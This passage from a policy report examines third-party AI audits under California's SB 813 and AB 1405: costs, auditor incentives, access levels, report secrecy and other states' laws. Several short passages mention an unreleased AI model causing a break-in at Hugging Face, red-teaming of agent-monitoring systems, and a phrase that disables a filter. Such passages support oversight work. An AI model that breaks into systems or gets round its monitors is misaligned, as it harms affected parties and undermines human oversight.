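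Auditors' annual registration fees go into a dedicated fund, which GovOps can spend only after the Legislature appropriates the money.

Fees can't pay for building the registry before it opens. They may not cover much of the cost in 2028 either, because under Newsom's order the registry should open in December 2027 but nobody has to register until 2029. If 20 auditors signed up early and split $5 million equally, each would owe $250,000, so most would wait. Taxpayers will probably have to cover most of the cost until 2029.

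After that, auditors will pass the fees on to their clients. If 100 auditors shared the whole cost and each did 20 audits a year, the fee would add $2,500 to $5,000 to the price of an audit. The increase might matter to a startup buying a small audit but would be negligible for a frontier developer.

No published cost estimate fits the final version of SB 813. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the abandoned standards commission to cost "tens of millions of dollars", mostly for outside AI experts, staff, office space and a portal where independent experts could submit safety standards. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises legislators on budgets, estimated that a separate proposal, a ballot measure creating a commission to oversee frontier AI companies, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would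 generally cover that cost.

On 22 September 2026, the final Senate analysis of SB 813 on CalMatters still listed the commission's cost, about four weeks after legislators had removed the commission from the bill. It also listed court costs of about $10,500 a day for lawsuits under the legal presumption that McNerney had dropped in January. Readers could easily mistake these for the costs of the law that Newsom signed.

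GovOps still has to write the IVO criteria, run the working groups and review applications. This work should cost far less than a commission would. But SB 813 has no fee clause, and GovOps may spend AB 1405's fund only on AB 1405. The general state budget will therefore have to pay for choosing IVOs unless the Legislature authorizes a fee.

### What an audit costs the company

Legislative staff estimated the bills' cost to the government but not the cost of an audit to a company. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of AB 1405 warned of "costly" audits, and the California Board of Accountancy predicted that costs would vary widely between auditors, but the analysis that quotes them includes no prices. The Chamber and three technology associations wrote in another letter, reproduced by CalMatters, that the field lacked the resources for "invariably complex audits".

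AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* quotes a state analysis that AB 1018, a separate bill by Bauer-Kahan on automated decisions, might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure covers the whole bill, which included appeals and a right to ask for a human decision as well as third-party audits, so it can't be used to estimate the price of an audit.

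Cost figures from elsewhere vary widely because "audit" covers different kinds of work. In its 2021 impact assessment for the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission forecast that verifying a typical high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500. That range was for ordinary products, such as hiring software, and is of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a frontier model.

Technical testing has its own costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 to run nine models on nine sets of tasks, a total of 21,730 attempts. That excludes the researchers' salaries and the work of inventing the tasks. Designing good tests can also take many hours. For *HCAST* (2025), a set of software tasks from METR, skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours attempting the tasks so that researchers could compare AI models with humans. At $100 an hour,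 that would cost more than $150,000 before anyone tested a model, although evaluators can reuse the results.

Incident investigations can be more expensive still. OpenAI covered $400,000 worth of tokens for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, which were spent on only seven days of the agents' activity. That sum excludes the investigators' time. Investigators may have to use AI to read so many records, so the cost rises with the size of the incident. The developer can also limit the inquiry by limiting the credits it provides.

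The cost of a controls audit depends more on staff time. If Ridgeline, the invented audit firm, assigned three people to Larkspur's safety framework for six weeks at $250 an hour each, the bill would be $180,000. Larkspur would also have to pay its own engineers to find logs and its lawyers to review them. A company that keeps poor records could easily spend more preparing for the audit than on the auditor.

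### Who pays when no law requires an audit?

A developer may pay for a voluntary audit because it wants to find problems, reassure customers or have evidence for a future lawsuit. A developer looking for problems has good reason to hire a harsh auditor and keep the report private, while one that wants to show the report to a customer, such as a hospital, or to a jury would prefer a favorable one.

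Customers could pay the auditors instead. A hospital that commissioned its own assessment of a diagnostic program would want to know about every flaw. But if 50 hospitals are considering the same program, each has a reason to wait for another to pay and then ask for a copy. They could share the cost, though someone would have to organize them.

Some evaluators rely on donors or governments for funding. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. The UK AI Security Institute uses public money to test models. These evaluators can publish an unwelcome result without losing a fee, but they still depend on developers for access and may depend heavily on a few donors. They also can't test every AI product that a hospital or bank might buy.

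Anthropic asked governments in June 2026 to fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators would be "financially independent of any given developer". It also called for funding for new organizations that hope to become evaluators. SB 813 and AB 1405 provide neither kind of funding.

### How the payment can bias an honest auditor

SB 813 forbids an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on its findings, and AB 1405's general independence rule would probably forbid this too. These rules remove the most direct financial incentive for bias, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which may give auditors a reason to report favorable findings.

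Suppose Ridgeline makes $60,000 in profit from each yearly audit of Larkspur and hopes to do five more, for a total of $300,000. If it gives Larkspur a failing report this year, the chance of losing the client rises from 10% to 60%, which costs Ridgeline $150,000 in expected future profit. Its fee for this year's audit is the same either way, so the contract satisfies the ban, but Ridgeline has a strong incentive to call a serious failure a minor one.

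Ridgeline might do this without lying. An auditor has to decide how many logs to sample, whether an explanation is convincing and whether three weeks of extra training produced a new model. Leaning slightly towards the client on each decision can change the audit's result.

Letting companies choose their auditors can bias audits even if no auditor is swayed by money. If five honest auditors disagree about how much testing a safety framework requires, a company can ask each about its methods and hire the most lenient. AB 1405 doesn't forbid this, and its public registry of auditors' procedures could make it easier.

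The risk of bias grows when one client provides much of an auditor's income. The April 2025 version of SB 813 would have required the Attorney General to write rules on the transparency of certifiers' revenue. Under the final law, an IVO must report relevant changes in its funding sources, but it doesn't have to disclose what share comes from its largest client. GovOps could ask for that figure in the application.

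### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, where certain factories had to submit an environmental audit each year. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

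- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were falsified.

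Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from better auditors replacing worse ones. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the largest polluters.

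The researchers made several changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one mattered. Random assignment might have done little without back-checks, because an auditor could still have saved effort by inventing readings. Back-checks might have produced most of the improvement even if the factories had kept paying the auditors.

The Gujarat results are highly relevant to AI but won't transfer exactly. A pollution auditor can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Gujarat's factories also had to send their audits to a regulator that could punish them, so they had a strong reason to want a false pass. A developer that buys a private audit to find its own mistakes doesn't have that reason. In California's voluntary audits, the risk of bias will be highest when the developer plans to show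 the report to customers or a court, and it would spread to more audits if they became compulsory.

### What changed after Enron

After the Enron scandal, the United States changed its rules for financial auditing but still let companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and inflated profits, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

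Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In companies listed on a stock exchange, a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its pay, so executives no longer choose who audits their accounts. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on an audit to change after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of past audits, much as the technical team in Gujarat repeated a selection of measurements.

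Inspections seem to have helped. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these tended to be the weaker ones. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn that the client might go out of business.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and some in countries that refused. The auditors the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it is consistent with the results from Gujarat.

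The evidence for rotation is less clear. A new auditor has less reason to protect its relationship with the company, but also knows less about the company. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client than later. Dishonest companies may be more likely to change auditors, so this doesn't show that new auditors cause fraud. But it suggests that forcing a developer to replace its auditor every two or three years could backfire, especially when few firms understand frontier AI. Changing only the lead auditor, as American accounting firms must, would preserve more of the team's knowledge.

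### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors, who wanted to know about bad bonds. Around 1970 they began charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could copy ratings without paying for them. The 50 hospitals in the earlier example would also be tempted to copy an audit instead of paying for it.

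Moody's began charging bond issuers before Standard & Poor's did, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose enough to close the gap. They rose most for bonds that would bring in larger fees or were of lower quality, as one would expect if the payments were causing the change.

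Competition did not solve the problem among credit rating agencies. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the ratings of the two older agencies rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The Senate Judiciary Committee had feared the same "race to the bottom" among AI certifiers.

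In 2010, after inflated ratings of mortgage-backed investments had contributed to the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would choose which credit rating agency rated each complex new investment. The commission reported in 2012 but never created the board. Legislators who want to stop AI developers from choosing their own auditors can expect similar opposition, and should probably require this in the law rather than ask a regulator to consider it.

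### Which remedies are in the California laws?

| Remedy | Evidence | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client assigns the auditor | Part of the successful Gujarat system | No | No |
| A common pool pays the auditor | Part of the successful Gujarat system | No; the client may pay at market rates | No; the client may pay a reasonable fee |
| Someone re-examines a sample of the auditor's work | Gujarat trial and inspections of financial auditors | Not required | Only possible after a complaint |
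| The auditor changes regularly | Mixed | No | No |
| Fees may not depend on the findings | Gujarat used fixed fees at first | Yes | Not expressly |

Back-checks are the easiest of the missing remedies to add, because they would work even while audits are voluntary and clients pay for them. GovOps could make back-checks a condition of IVO designation. Each year it might pick one assessment from each IVO and ask another expert to repeat part of it. The developer would have to agree to this when it hired the IVO and keep a copy of the tested model.

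AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so an inspector would have something to examine, but GovOps can investigate only after receiving a report of misconduct. The Legislature could allow random inspections with a short amendment. California already requires accounting firms that do this kind of work to undergo a peer review every three years, and those reviews could probably include AI audits.

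The state might also be able to reward accuracy by paying IVOs a bonus for work that passes a back-check. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the results of an assessment, but this bonus would depend on whether the IVO was right, whatever it had found. GovOps would need money for the bonuses, and it would help if the Legislature clarified that the ban doesn't apply to them.

Random assignment and pooled payment are much harder without a mandate. If GovOps assigned Larkspur a strict auditor, Larkspur could cancel the audit. A company that expected a bad result would have little reason to contribute to a pool. Under a mandate, each large developer could pay a fixed charge whatever its auditors found, and GovOps could draw an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. GovOps's suggestion that officials assign evaluations and Anthropic's proposal for a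 state-run fund would together come close to the Gujarat system.

Even then, the draw would make little difference if only two organizations could test a model for biological weapons risk. The state would also have to set the fee carefully, because if it paid too little, auditors would be less thorough and the best ones might refuse the work.

### The case for letting clients pay

When companies pay for their own audits, the state doesn't have to fund them, and the cost falls on the businesses that create the risk and profit from the product. If California paid for every AI audit, it would have to ration them, and a budget crisis could stop them.

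Having developers pay auditors may also help the field grow faster. A developer can hire an auditor next month, while a public fund would need legislation, staff and rules on who gets the money. An analysis on CalMatters cites a 2024 KPMG survey in which 80% of business leaders expected third-party review to become an integral part of ensuring ethical AI, though that doesn't mean they will pay for it. The same analysis says many AI audit firms exist largely because New York City requires audits of hiring software, which suggests that legal requirements create more demand than good intentions do. Still, the companies in New York paid for those audits, so a mandate can expand the field without public money.

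Supporters of client payment also argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. An auditor that approves a dangerous product may lose its other clients, as Arthur Andersen did after the Enron scandal. A large firm with many clients can therefore gain more from protecting its reputation than from keeping any one of them.

But reputation deters bad audits only if people find out about them. Enron's investors found out when the company went bankrupt, and bondholders find out when a borrower stops paying. A careless audit of a frontier model might have no visible consequence for years, and the auditor would keep its good name, because most models will not cause a catastrophe even if their safeguards are weak. Back-checks would expose some careless audits before an accident did, so reputation would be a better safeguard even if developers continued to pay the auditors.

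## What access will auditors get, and who will see their findings?

An auditor can report only on what she has seen, even if she has no financial reason to go easy on a client. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 gives auditors a right to examine a developer's models, records or staff, and neither requires anyone to publish what an audit finds. Auditors will have to negotiate access and publication with developers, who can always hire someone less demanding.

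### What a contract has to supply

The text of AB 1405 on CalMatters mentions an auditor's access only once, where it requires the audit report to disclose any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. This implies that an auditee may withhold information or access. GovOps can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor, but the law doesn't let it demand a developer's logs on an auditor's behalf.

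The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy does not mention access to models or records. An IVO must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, but the developer can still withhold evidence that would have changed them.

Outsiders depend on developers' goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Amodei has said Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised evaluators access like an employee's. But a company can withdraw such a promise on its own unless it also signs a contract.

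The contract between Ridgeline, the invented audit firm, and Larkspur, the invented developer, should list the models, documents and staff Ridgeline can access, and for how long. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators receive anything else they ask for unless the developer explains a specific reason for refusing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independent mediation for disputes, so that an argument over one set of logs doesn't use up the time for the whole audit.

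Larkspur should also agree not to look at Ridgeline's private tests or train its models on them. Otherwise next year's model might do well only because it was trained on the questions.

The contract should also say how the auditor will treat a refusal to share information. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason, as standards for financial auditors already provide. AB 1405 only requires Ridgeline to report that the information is missing. If Larkspur refused to produce the logs of a safety test, Ridgeline could write that it had not seen them, without explaining why. A stricter contract would require Ridgeline to treat the test as if Larkspur had not run it.

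### From public use to internal records

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from ordinary public use to full "white-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar scale and adds access to the company's records and people.

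| Access | What the assessor can do | What this can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Test the released product as a customer | Whether the public safeguards fail | Dangers before release, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Black-box | Question a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards off | Whether the model readily shows a dangerous ability | Rare abilities, or ones that take skill to bring out |
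| Grey-box | See some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | How likely a dangerous answer is, even if it never appears | Much of what happens inside the model |
| White-box | Examine the whole model and train it further | Abilities that questioning alone does not reveal | Whether staff followed the company's procedures |
| Records and staff | Read logs and minutes, and interview employees | Whether the company did what it promised | Anything the company conceals |

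When a chatbot refuses to write attack code, a customer can't tell whether the model is able to write it. An evaluator with black-box access can ask for a version without the refusals. The evaluator may also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, which can show whether it failed at a task or refused to attempt it.

Black-box testing is bad at detecting rare events. If a model produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing one. With grey-box access, she can see the probability the model gave to each possible next word and use these probabilities to estimate how likely a particular attack is, without waiting for the model to write it.

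White-box access also lets an evaluator retrain the model. She might train it on a few hundred examples of attack code and then repeat the test. If the model now succeeds, someone who stole its weights could do the same. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who can see a model's internal activity can also search for weaknesses more effectively than one who can only prompt it.

None of this would have exposed Larkspur's mistake in the earlier SB 53 example, which Ridgeline found by comparing the test log with the released model. For an audit of legal compliance, access to records and staff may matter more than access to the weights, even though developers guard the weights most closely. An IVO that measures what models can do needs the weights more than the records and staff.

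*Frontier AI Auditing* lists many other useful records, including board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power. Computing records can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Interviews can show that staff routinely skip a step the written procedure requires.

The paper also warns that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, because a developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones with weaker safeguards and broader permissions. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, so a thorough audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

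The labels for these levels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator with black-box access may see the chain of thought, while *Frontier AI Auditing* gives it as an example of what grey-box access adds. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" would leave room for dispute, so Ridgeline should list the specific items it wants.

### What depth costs

Deeper access is only useful if auditors have enough time to use it. An audit at the lowest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* takes from a few weeks to a few months, and the paper loosely estimates that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system, reads a limited set of documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. Such an audit can find an obvious dangerous ability or a glaring gap in a written policy, but not a failure by staff to follow the policy.

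An audit at the next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads training logs and interviews staff in several departments. She could catch a developer that had published only its best results, but probably not one that was hiding a whole training run. To catch hidden training runs, the paper proposes two higher levels, which would give auditors continuous access and cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

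These prices for frontier developers suggest that the cheapest audit of a frontier model will rely mainly on the developer's own statements. Auditing a hiring program would cost much less.

Developers have legitimate security and competitive reasons to limit access. The weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable, and an outsider's laptop may be easier to break into than the developer's servers. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help a competitor work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

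Other industries handle similar problems with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and AI developers could do the same. Technical solutions are less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in which secure hardware protected both the model and the evaluator's tests. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide it, but notes that existing facilities fall short of what is possible.

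### What developers have shown outsiders so far

In 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best arrangements gave evaluators somewhat more access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by January 2026 developers in trials with METR and Apollo had provided chains of thought, versions of models without refusals and a few internal documents. They had also allowed one staff interview and given private assurances about specific claims. Evaluators can do little to check such assurances, so a report that relies on them is partly the developer's self-assessment.

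Evaluators also had practical problems. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of a test, which made the earlier results useless, or allowed too few questions for a proper test. Some software faults appeared only after hours of testing, and an evaluator with five days can't easily start again.

In March 2026, METR worked inside a developer for the first time, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats this as proof that such visits are feasible and worthwhile. It is good evidence for both, but one person examined only part of one safeguard, which is too little to vouch for the company as a whole.

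The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was larger but shorter. METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days. They could not question the model involved, so they could not rerun the events with different instructions to see whether it behaved better. They also could not look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There were far too many records for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

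On each of these visits, outsiders saw things that black-box testing could not have revealed, such as the agents' messages to one another. The visits also show why a report should state its limits. A reader who knew only that two independent groups had investigated OpenAI might reasonably assume they had been able to test the model.

### Who receives the findings?

| Document | Who must receive it | Must anyone publish it? |
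|---|---|---|
| Report of a covered AI audit | The auditee | No |
| Registered auditor's standard operating procedure | GovOps | Yes, GovOps must, but the auditor may remove trade secrets |
| An IVO's assessment of a model | SB 813 names no recipient | No |
| An IVO's annual report on its methods and funding | GovOps and the Legislature | No |

AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to publish their findings or send them to the state, but it doesn't forbid them to publish. Whether they can publish will therefore depend on their contracts with the companies they audit, and most companies will surely ask for confidentiality.

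Secrecy matters much more when a company uses an audit to persuade others than when it wants only to find its own mistakes. Larkspur could announce that a registered auditor had found its release procedures sound, without mentioning that Ridgeline reported never seeing the logs for the largest model. AB 1405 regulates what the auditor writes but not what the audited company says about it. SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making some misleading statements about their safety frameworks, but most companies that use AI are not frontier developers.

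*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a way to prevent this. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. Ridgeline could require this in its contract, but it might lose the business to a rival that didn't.

Outsiders can still obtain a private report, though this is likely only after something has gone wrong. GovOps could obtain one while investigating a complaint against the auditor. A company that relied on an audit in court would probably have to give the other side the report, including the page on its limits.

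An IVO may redact from its annual report whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These redactions can apply to the copies sent to GovOps and the Legislature, so the state may know no more than the public.

SB 813 requires the IVO to describe and justify each redaction in "any published version" of the document, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a version. The IVO may shorten the explanation if a full one would reveal the secret. The law also gives nobody an express right to read the original text. GovOps could fix most of these problems by posting the reports on its website and making access to the originals a condition of designation.

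### The argument over secrecy

Critics of secrecy have mostly written about AI evaluation in general, not about the two California laws. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage of AVERI and his co-authors complain that developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, which regulators and the public rarely see. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some developers, often including Google DeepMind, mention outside evaluators in their reports on new models without naming them, which makes it hard to ask the evaluators what they did.

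Many of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI and would benefit if developers had to give assessors more access, which is a reason to be cautious about how much access they say is necessary. It doesn't weaken their complaint about unnamed evaluators, which anyone can check by reading the developers' reports.

In September, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared findings could expose trade secrets. Both companies had supported the California laws weeks earlier.

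Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cutting passages to protect confidential information. A right of approval is more worrying, because a company could use it to block a report that contains no secrets. Cuts do less harm if someone other than the company decides what is confidential.

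The two California laws partly answer the critics. An auditor who must state the limits of her access can't present a superficial check to the auditee as a thorough one. But the customer or journalist who most needs that warning may never read it. SB 813's rule on describing redactions helps even less, because it covers an IVO's methods and funding but not its findings.

A better defense of secrecy is that some findings would help attackers. If Ridgeline discovered a phrase that switched off Larkspur's filter, it would be reckless to publish the phrase before Larkspur fixed the problem. In biology, even the test questions and answer key may be too dangerous to release. Published tests also lose their value once developers have trained models on them.

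These are good reasons to delay a report or remove passages from it, but not to hide its conclusion. Learning that Larkspur released a model without running the tests it had promised wouldn't help an attacker. Brundage and his co-authors accept that some information should stay private, but think this explains only part of what developers leave out. They point to the security firms that companies hire to break into their systems, and note that these firms report privately at first so that the company can fix the problems. The paper argues that findings should eventually become public so that other companies can learn from them.

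Developers might also commission fewer audits if they had to publish every result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they may fear legal trouble or damage to their reputation if evaluators uncover wrongdoing. As long as audits are voluntary, this objection is serious because a private audit that leads to repairs is better than no audit. But the objection doesn't apply to a company that advertises its audit. California could let companies keep their reports private unless they cite them in public, in which case they would have to release the audit's scope, conclusions and limits.

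*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a compromise for evaluators who work inside developers. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the missing passages affected the conclusions. If a serious problem remained unsolved, the evaluator would take it to the company's board and, as the practice matured, to a government body.

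GovOps could write much of this into its criteria for IVOs, since it must consider whether a developer controls an IVO's conclusions. It could also borrow from AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking whether assessments meet AEF-1's standards for disclosing who the evaluator was, what the assessment covered, and any limits on access or publication.

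The agency has less authority under AB 1405. It can adopt further standards for auditors' independence and conduct, which could perhaps include a ban on contracts that let a client suppress bad findings. It probably could not make auditees publish reports or open their records, because almost all the law's duties apply to auditors.

On 7 December 2026, Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on a proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor working inside Larkspur would still need a right to read the logs and question the staff, and the public would learn her findings only if the law or her contract let her publish them.

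## What do audit laws elsewhere require, and have they worked?

Illinois gives auditors the right to see a developer's records, which California's two laws do not. From 2028, it will also require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, which no other state does. New York State dropped a similar plan before passing its own law, and the European Union relies mainly on a voluntary code. The best evidence of how an AI audit mandate works in practice comes from New York City's law on hiring software, and it is discouraging. Few of the employers that researchers checked had posted an audit.

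| Place | Who must have an outside check | Who does it | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Nobody | A registered auditor or IVO, if a company hires one | No set interval | The client | None for companies |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Yearly from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
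| New York State | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable models that signed the code | Qualified outside evaluators | For each new model, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York City | Employers that rely heavily on hiring software | An independent auditor | Yearly | The public, in summary | $500, then $1,500 per violation |

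### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue and the ten subjects a safety framework must cover. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer could hardly avoid all three markets.

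The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results.

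The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" include the model. An auditor who wanted to rerun a hacking test might have to argue that she could not check the framework without doing so.

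The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, which AB 1405 does not expressly require. The report must also explain any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

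The Illinois act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. If Larkspur, the invented developer from the earlier examples, reported an incident a week late, its auditor might have no duty to mention it unless Larkspur's framework had promised prompt reporting. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly than the text does, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

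The first reports may also take a while to appear. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit beforehand.

Illinois has no registry and does not approve auditors, so a California firm could do audits there. Registration under AB 1405 would not prove that the firm was competent. The IVO designation would be better evidence of technical skill, though Illinois does not formally recognize it. An IVO that only tests models would also need people who know how to audit a company's controls.

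Ridgeline, the invented audit firm, could sensibly do both states' work at once, because the two frameworks cover the same topics. But it would have to reconcile the states' rules on keeping evidence. From 2029, AB 1405 requires it to keep the evidence behind its results for ten years, while Illinois lets Larkspur forbid it to copy anything. Illinois doesn't require that restriction, so Ridgeline should negotiate the right to keep its evidence before it takes the job.

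Ridgeline might need to register in California even for an audit that Larkspur orders only to comply with Illinois law, because SB 53 already requires most of the controls that the Illinois law covers. AB 1405's exception for audits under earlier laws might exempt Ridgeline if "another law" includes the laws of other states.

The Illinois act has the same weaknesses that the Gujarat trial found in the old system of pollution audits. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the report goes to an Attorney General who can fine the developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer has good reason to want a lenient audit. The act doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of the auditor's work. Unlike AB 1405, it also doesn't expressly ban auditors from auditing their own work or negotiating for a job with the client, although general auditing standards would probably cover both.

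### New York State

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires no audits. Legislators removed a third-party audit requirement before the bill passed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), doesn't contain one. Some law firms describe the act differently. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the bill Hochul signed in December 2025 required annual audits and that amendments removed the requirement in March 2026. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the act as requiring developers to audit their safety protocols.

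The December text required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for "third parties to replicate the testing procedure". This would have helped auditors, but the March amendments removed it. Without such a record, an outsider who gets a different result can't easily tell whether the developer's test was wrong or the two tests differed. The amendments also dropped a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

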